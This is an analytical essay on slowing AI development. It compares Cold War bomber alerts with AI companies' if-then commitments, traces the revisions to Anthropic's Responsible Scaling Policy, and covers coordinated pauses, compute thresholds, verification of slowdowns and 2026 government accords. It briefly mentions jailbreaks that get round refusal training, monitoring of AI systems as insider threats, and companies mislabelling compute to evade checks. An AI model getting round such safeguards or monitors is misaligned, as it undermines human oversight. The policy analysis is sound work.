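The best contemporary defence of keeping bombers safe in the air comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he studied whether two rational opponents could drive each other towards war through fear of each other's fears. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that accidents do not cause wars unless someone decides to attack. The danger therefore depends on how much leaders believe they will lose by waiting.

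Schelling accepted, for the sake of argument, that airborne alert might cause more accidents. But if part of the American force was already safe in the air, leaders who saw an ambiguous warning would feel less need to act before they had checked it. Soviet leaders, knowing this, would have less reason to fear a hasty American attack and could wait too. Airborne alert could therefore cause more accidents while making each one less likely to lead to war.

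The argument holds for bombers but only partly for missiles. Bombers in the air guarantee some retaliation, but they don't protect missiles in their silos. A president who wanted to use those missiles before Soviet warheads destroyed them would still have had to decide within minutes. According to the National Security Archive, American planners continued to give high priority to being able to strike Soviet nuclear forces as quickly as possible after a warning.

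Nobody fired a missile or launched the bombers during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so these cases cannot show whether having bombers in the air would have calmed a president facing a more convincing warning. By then submarines also gave the United States a force that could survive an attack without taking off or firing early. In 1960 Schelling had described the choice between spending on better warning, which lets leaders react faster, and spending on weapons that can survive without warning, which lets them wait. Submarines do much of what recallable bombers were meant to do, and they do not have to move towards the enemy whenever radar shows something strange.

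### Standing down

White's claim that a false alarm carried no risk was true only if the Soviet Union did not respond. Soviet commanders who saw the American bombers coming might have launched their own, and those would still have been in the air when the American bombers turned back.

Schelling saw that ending such an alert could be as difficult as starting one. While both sides are on high alert, each is hard to surprise. If one side stands down first, its bombers return to base and need fuel while the other side is still ready to attack. Even if both sides know the original alarm was false, they may be afraid to stand down. He recommended that the two governments plan in advance how to stand down together, and suggested that each might temporarily accept observers it would never normally allow.

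President George H. W. Bush took US bombers off alert in September 1991, as the Cold War was ending. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that Soviet heavy bombers would stay off alert too, with their nuclear weapons in storage.

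## Company commitments triggered by AI capabilities

The American bomber crews of 1958 turned back unless they received an order to continue. Some AI companies later promised to follow a similar rule and stop development if a model became dangerous before they had the safeguards to control it. Such a promise requires a company to change very little until the dangerous capability appears.

Holden Karnofsky described if-then commitments, as he called them, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He had helped to develop the idea the year before. A developer making such a commitment chooses a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for it, and states which safeguards must be in place if the capability appears. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or stops developing it, until they are.

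### Capability, test, safeguard and pause

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer should not release such a model, or even store it, without two safeguards. The first must prevent users from getting this help, even with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round the model's training to refuse. The second must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training to refuse.

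Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is difficult. The most informative experiment would ask people without expertise to make a real one, some with the model's help and some without, which is far too dangerous. Researchers can run safer laboratory versions with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, but these are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quick question-and-answer tests. Because these tests are easier than making a weapon, a model that fails them is unlikely to be much help to a terrorist, but one that passes might still be useless in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present.

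If-then commitments appealed to people who disagreed about the risk. Someone who expected the capability within a year could support the commitment because it would soon bring in strong safeguards, while someone who thought the capability would never appear could support it because the company would have to do little more than run tests. Likewise, experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and at 25% could both favour the hedge in the earlier worked example. But an if-then commitment only postpones the argument, because the two sides must later agree on whether the capability has appeared.

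### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 set stricter rules for models that could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack. The company promised to pause development and release if it needed time to put the required safeguards in place. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

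Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The company had therefore promised to wait for safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities before anyone had described what those safeguards would be.

Until October 2024 the company relied on tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0 then shifted the burden of proof by requiring the company to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not make that case, it had to strengthen its safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

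Anthropic also admitted that it had broken some of its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. In one area it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe. The new version extended the time allowed between rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict it with confidence. These changes were sensible, but they set a pattern of Anthropic deciding for itself when its rules were too strict.

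### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed to implement the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, though it gave no figure.

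Karnofsky had recommended this buffer, and it worked because the precaution imposed so little burden that ambiguous evidence could justify it. A company needs much clearer evidence to justify stopping. Suppose that releasing a model that has crossed the threshold would cause an expected loss of 100, and that safeguards would prevent 80% of that loss but impose a loss of 5 themselves. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 6%. A pause that prevents the whole loss of 100 but itself imposes a loss of 60 is worthwhile only if that chance is above 60%. If tests leave experts with estimates between 20% and 50%, all of them should support the safeguards and none should support the pause.

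Just over a week before it activated the safeguards, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees with access. This argument is plausible, but the company could have made it long before the deadline.

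### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change.

One was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity" in testing. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not make a convincing public case when it was unsure itself.

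Anthropic also blamed the political climate. It had expected governments to see the danger more clearly by the time models reached the higher levels. Instead, policymakers had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress in the US federal government.

Anthropic argued that no company acting alone could provide the safeguards for the higher levels. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

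Anthropic could have technically kept the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by setting easy requirements for AI Safety Levels 4 and 5 (ASL-4 and ASL-5), but it rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. Version 3.0 (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

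Another argument in the new policy is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the formula for valuing a hedge, this argument concerns Δe, the share of the loss that the response averts. If Anthropic's models account for a third of the total risk, a pause by Anthropic alone can prevent at most about a third of the expected loss, unless rivals follow. It might prevent less if customers move to a more careless company.

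These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests make it harder to persuade others, but they had not stopped Anthropic from acting on its own in 2025. The political climate changed faster than the company expected, since by autumn the White House was promoting outside evaluators inside AI companies. The impossible safeguards are the best reason for a new policy, because promising to wait for them amounts to promising to stop indefinitely. Yet Anthropic gave up that promise because it feared a future in which it paused while reckless rivals pressed on, a situation that it wrote "has not yet arisen".

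The old promise was also less rigid than the company's account implies. A footnote added in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. It could have kept its promise to pause and used this exception if needed.

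### What happens if a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic replaced its general rule on delay with commitments to delay that depend on its rivals. These apply mainly to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest on the company's policy page on 2 December. It keeps the competitor rules of version 3.0.

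| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Yes, until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
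| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
| A competitor is close behind and cannot make a strong argument for safety | No commitment |

The policy does not list the situation in the last row, so that row is inferred from the other three. A pause would be hardest in that situation, which may also be the most likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. With a lead that short, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no rival was about to catch up. A single careless competitor is enough to stop the second rule from applying.

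Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April, after readers asked for clarity, it added a statement in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In the current version it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the rules do not require it, but this gives outsiders no rule to hold it to.

According to Karnofsky, OpenAI also promised in its 2024 framework to stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards, and Google DeepMind promised in its 2024 framework to put a model on hold, or add further precautions, if the model reached a warning level too early.

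OpenAI and Google DeepMind both made allowance for competitors in 2025. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protections, but it set out no procedure for deciding this. OpenAI's wording was more demanding because it required the company to justify any loosening. Anthropic's rules instead list the situations in which it must delay, but all three approaches let a company take fewer precautions if a rival has done so.

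### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's new arrangement faced its first serious test within nine months. Under version 3.4, the company meets its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal speed and AI's contribution to research plausibly explains much of the increase.

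Doubling the speed of progress is a high bar because each year's gains multiply the last year's. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two years of that progress into one would mean an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic found this threshold hard to define. In February 2026 it asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April it explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company reasoned that a steady pace would not indicate runaway acceleration. Under this change, a large contribution from AI might not count until overall progress had visibly accelerated.

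In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, a difference too small to measure reliably.

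Experts who studied the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in early November that it had, although she works at METR and relied on her colleagues' published report. Outsiders had less evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said that publishing this evidence could help other AI developers speed up.

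In an amendment to its stock market prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself, although it was uncertain.

Basing the decision on expectations was reasonable because evidence of acceleration arrives late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, and Anthropic had admitted in its prospectus that it had noticed past accelerations only after they happened. A forecast can give more warning but is harder for others to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

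Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, whereas under the 2025 policy a model that crossed the equivalent threshold would have had to wait for adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. It must publish regular reports on the results, with outside review. Its recommendations for the industry go much further, calling for a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor even the best-resourced states could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

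### A pause that the policy did not require

On 30 November, less than three weeks after the disclosure, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model anyway. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values) and the security of its weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

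Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If its lead over its nearest rival were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do lasting damage, though a single day's trading is weak evidence.

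Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei, its chief executive, suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The 14-day wait is a small burden, but trying it will at least show whether such a rule is workable.

This delay is the best evidence that Anthropic will slow down on its own. Before it, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October prospectus to mean that the company would slow its development only if the whole industry did. The delay shows that this reading was partly wrong. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and can end it at any time, and nobody outside the company can tell what result in January would count as good enough.

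### Did Anthropic withdraw the option as it neared use?

The strongest criticism of version 3.0 is its timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a lower research threshold, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Two weeks later it dropped the promise to pause. Less than nine months after that, it announced that it had met the higher threshold. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had led to a pause.

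Anthropic's defence is partly that it was honest. It expected to reach levels at which it could not comply, and it preferred to say so in advance rather than break the promise later or reinterpret it to avoid keeping it. That is better than failing quietly. Critics can reply that the company could have made a narrower promise that still covered close competition, such as a fixed pause of two or three months while it sought agreement from its rivals. The six-week delay in November suggests that a limited pause was feasible.

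Another defence is that the aim was always regulation. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that one of the main purposes of voluntary commitments was to test a possible framework for regulation and build agreement around it. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, but he made this argument well before anyone needed it as a defence. On this view, the 2023 policy was a prototype, and nobody should have expected one company to restrain itself indefinitely while its competitors did not.

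The argument is right about the idea's purpose but does not refute the complaint. Karnofsky's own example also required a developer to hold back a dangerous model if it could not provide the safeguards. Anthropic presented its policy to the public as a commitment about its own conduct, not as a draft law. If the company meant to pause only alongside others, it could have said so in 2023, and governments would have known not to rely on it.

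The strongest reply is that a company that stops alone might make the world less safe. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes that a careful company at the frontier can pull its rivals towards better practices, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

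Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that companies copy each other's safety practices, but thinks they also copy each other's haste. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, then encouraging everyone to race towards them does too little for safety to justify the haste. The disagreement depends on how much rivals would slow down if Anthropic did and how much of the danger would remain if every company were as careful as Anthropic, and nobody has measured either well.

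The competition argument is strong against an unlimited pause but much weaker against a short one, which would leave the company close to the frontier of AI development and able to continue its safety research. Version 3.0 removed the obligation to make either kind of pause.

### What the promise secured

The safeguards are the clearest success. By 2024 Anthropic's security and safety teams had greatly increased hiring so that ASL-3 measures would be ready when a model needed them. The company also credits the policy with making its classifiers more accurate. Because Anthropic had built these safeguards before the test results were clear, it could release Claude Opus 4 with protection and without a long delay. The safeguards have kept some of their value under the new policy, since Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve them.

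OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and by the time Karnofsky wrote his primer, 16 companies had announced that they intended to have one. Some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but some of these companies would probably have acted anyway, because governments and researchers were exploring the same approach, including at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks by law.

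Everything else in the commitment depended on agreement about when a model had become dangerous, and the commitment did not produce that agreement. In the formula, r is the chance that decisive information arrives before the option expires. For biological weapons, that information has not arrived, because each laboratory trial covers a model that newer ones have overtaken. For automated research, Anthropic made a decision in November, before it believed any current model had crossed the threshold. That was early enough to strengthen safeguards, but the decision rested on a forecast, so it could not settle the matter for rivals or governments.

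Follow-through, q, depends on what the company has to do. Anthropic's record on safeguards is good, as it adopted them in 2025 on ambiguous evidence when it could have argued for waiting. Its record on pausing consists of one withdrawn promise and one voluntary delay. The company also has a particular incentive to avoid a long pause at this threshold. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as placing automated AI research at the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies are just as dangerous.

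A company's promise to stop can do harm if other people relax because of it. Otherwise, a promise that costs almost nothing to make is worth having even if there is only a 10% chance that the company will keep it. In the earlier worked example, a free hedge with 10% follow-through would reduce expected losses by 1.8 when the chance of catastrophe is 3%. If the promise made regulators or the public complacent enough to raise that chance to 4%, it would add 9.25 to expected losses, about five times the reduction. An increase of only 0.2 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

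It is not clear that any government held back because it trusted these policies, and the new laws suggest that some did the opposite. But the laws build on the companies' frameworks, which are a weak foundation if companies can rewrite them at will. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. It published and explained each change, so outsiders could see what it had given up, but they had no way to prevent it.

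## Preparing governments and rival developers to slow AI later

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because a company that stops alone may achieve little while its rivals carry on. That objection would be much weaker if every leading developer slowed down together. But companies and governments would struggle to organise a joint slowdown in the weeks after a warning proved true. Before then, they need a shared trigger for slowing down, a way to verify that rivals comply, legal authority, and someone able to give the order.

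All four have to work at once. If each has a 70% chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that all four are ready is only 24%. Raising each chance to 90% would raise the combined chance to 66%.

### Plans for a joint slowdown

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe how rival AI developers could pause together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. Researchers then study the capability and develop precautions, and the companies resume once they meet agreed safety conditions. A developer that finds a danger falls less far behind its rivals this way than if it stopped alone, so it has less reason to hide a bad result.

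The scheme could rely on public pressure, a formal agreement between developers, a single auditor that tests all of their models, or a law. As of late 2026, the companies are closest to the public-pressure version.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. They want this to lead to a later halt. No such international system exists, and building one would probably require records of where advanced chips are, inspectors with access to data centres, and laws that let governments restrict what the chips do.

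Amodei (2026) makes a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. If he is right, the option to slow down is more valuable now, because researchers could learn more during the extra time.

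### Agreeing when to slow down

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk, computing power and model capabilities as possible triggers. Risk is the ideal measure. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. But nobody can estimate the risks of AI that reliably. Computing power is easy to measure, even early in development, but it is a poor guide to danger. They recommend using computing power to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and a model's capabilities to decide when its developer must take further precautions.

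Capabilities make a good shared trigger only if everyone defines them the same way. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that company policies are too vague and too different for outsiders to compare. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable readers could interpret differently. Pistillo suggests that standards bodies draw up a common list of precursors, the component abilities that lead to a dangerous capability, so that companies could act on the same early signs.

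He also cites British government guidance that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a useful test, and Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research did badly on it in 2026, when experts who had studied the same evidence disagreed.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, recommends tracking pretraining loss as a more objective measure. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to follow instructions, and a lower loss generally indicates a more capable model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how this could work as a trigger. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand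 and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

This design is promising because it specifies both when to stop and what would allow a company to continue. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model much more dangerous. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

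OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves, although Pachocki acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. Publishing a curve does not oblige a company to stop at any point on it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicts that agreement among all the leading developers will be difficult.

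### How computing-power triggers go out of date

Existing laws use computing power to decide which models need scrutiny. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes the developer uses Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

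| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 135 |

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss increasingly capable models. After two years, a developer could stay just below it and train a model that would have needed 36 times as much computing power at the start. To keep covering models of the same capability, regulators would have to halve the threshold about every four and a half months. Starting at 10²⁵ operations, as the EU has done, would delay the problem by only about 15 months.

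The last column shows how a monitored halt could stop being an option. Inspectors might find every data centre with 29,000 advanced chips, but finding every group of 800 would be much harder. Newer, faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

Kaplan's account of how Anthropic trained its 2026 models suggests that the problem already exists. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

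Models below California's threshold are exempt from the parts of the state's law that apply to individual models, such as the duty to publish a report when releasing a new frontier model. The developer still has company-wide duties if any of its models exceeds the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably covers most of these Claude models, though Kaplan says many used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations.

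Kaplan's account supports the direction of the sixfold estimate but not its size, because it does not compare the computing power needed for the same capability at two dates. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that the new training methods of 2026 cut the computing power needed by a factor of about three. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, matching it with those methods would still take about 10²⁶.

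If the annual improvement were threefold, regulators would have to halve the threshold every seven or eight months instead of every four or five. A fixed threshold would still fail within a few years.

Another participant in the discussion concluded more narrowly that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed and that an international pause could not last as long. That seems right, but how long a pause could last depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a slowdown that also restricted research would probably delay those improvements.

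The European Commission can also lower the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. From January 2027, California's technology department must review the definitions in the state's law every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### Checking that rivals have slowed down

A company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have done the same. Dean and Larsen propose checking how companies divide their computing power (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). Each company would log every job on its chips, including the type of work, the model involved and the hours used. It would then publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% during one, when 51% goes to serving customers.

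A slowdown of this kind has two advantages over shutting down data centres. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models, and they could quickly move the chips back to research if the warning proved false.

But companies would have a strong incentive to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. The logs would not cover a data centre that the company kept secret.

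Anthropic has begun some of the necessary measurement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders it has promised access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

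Even a well-placed evaluator may be unable to reassure competitors. For example, Anthropic cut material from METR's published assessment, which left rivals with little evidence for checking the assessment's conclusions. Alaga and Schuett suggest a shared auditor, which could avoid this problem by comparing several companies' secrets without publishing them.

Verification between countries is much less advanced. Amodei praises the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could carry a warning but would not show whether anyone had acted on it. According to Pistillo, seventeen Chinese developers promised in 2024 to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but that promise was voluntary too. Without inspections, a government that suspected a rival of training models in secret might speed up its own work, much as bombers on alert alarmed the other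 side.

### Which rules require anyone to stop?

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies must monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee the process.

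In early December the signatories agreed to have outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so missing a deadline carries no legal penalty. A separate American order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

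Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

| Measure | Legally binding? | What it requires | Must anyone stop at a shared threshold? |
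|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Monitoring, audits, board oversight and fixing problems | No |
| American order on new models | No | Asks for a preview before release | No |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Publishing and following a safety framework, and reporting serious incidents | No, but a company must follow any rule on stopping in its own framework |
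| EU AI Act | Yes | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents | Not automatically, but the Commission can order a model off the market |
| EU code of practice | No, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act | Deciding whether to proceed by comparing a model's risks with stated criteria | No, because each company sets its own criteria |

California's law is stronger than a reporting rule because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would have made it harder for Anthropic to ignore its old promise to pause, but would not have stopped the company from withdrawing it.

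The EU's code comes closest to an if-then commitment. Signatories promise to state in advance which risks they would find unacceptable, and to base their decisions about developing and releasing a model on those criteria. But signatories could set very different limits, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

### Who could give the order?

The European Commission comes closest to being an authority with standby power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model that breaks them. But its power covers only the European market, so it could keep a dangerous model from European customers while the developer went on training and using it in California.

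The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The task force can press companies to meet the accord's deadlines, but no federal law was written to let the task force or any official order them to stop training. A president could try to order a stop under general emergency powers, though companies would probably challenge the order in court.

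Companies cannot easily fill the gap alone, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Alaga and Schuett identified this problem in 2023, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Common limits that each company adopts individually, as Pachocki proposes, might carry less legal risk than a formal agreement, but a company could abandon them more easily.

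Legal risk delayed the swine flu vaccine in 1976, until Congress passed a law on liability. A short law could now remove a similar legal risk for AI companies by permitting them to share evidence of danger and slow down together under government supervision. Amodei's outline for legislation, published in November, goes further by including limits on how fast AI can improve itself and a wider framework for controlling the pace of development. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's view that a federal law should set minimum standards and leave states mostly free to exceed them. Congress has not passed such a law.

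### Prepare, slow down now, or avoid standby powers?

The case for preparing now and deciding later is that preparation costs little compared with a slowdown, but governments need months or years to pass laws, train inspectors and test audits. Monitoring also becomes harder with every year of delay, as the chip table shows. People who disagree about the danger can support these steps for the same reason they could support if-then commitments. However, companies may treat preparation as a substitute for acting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

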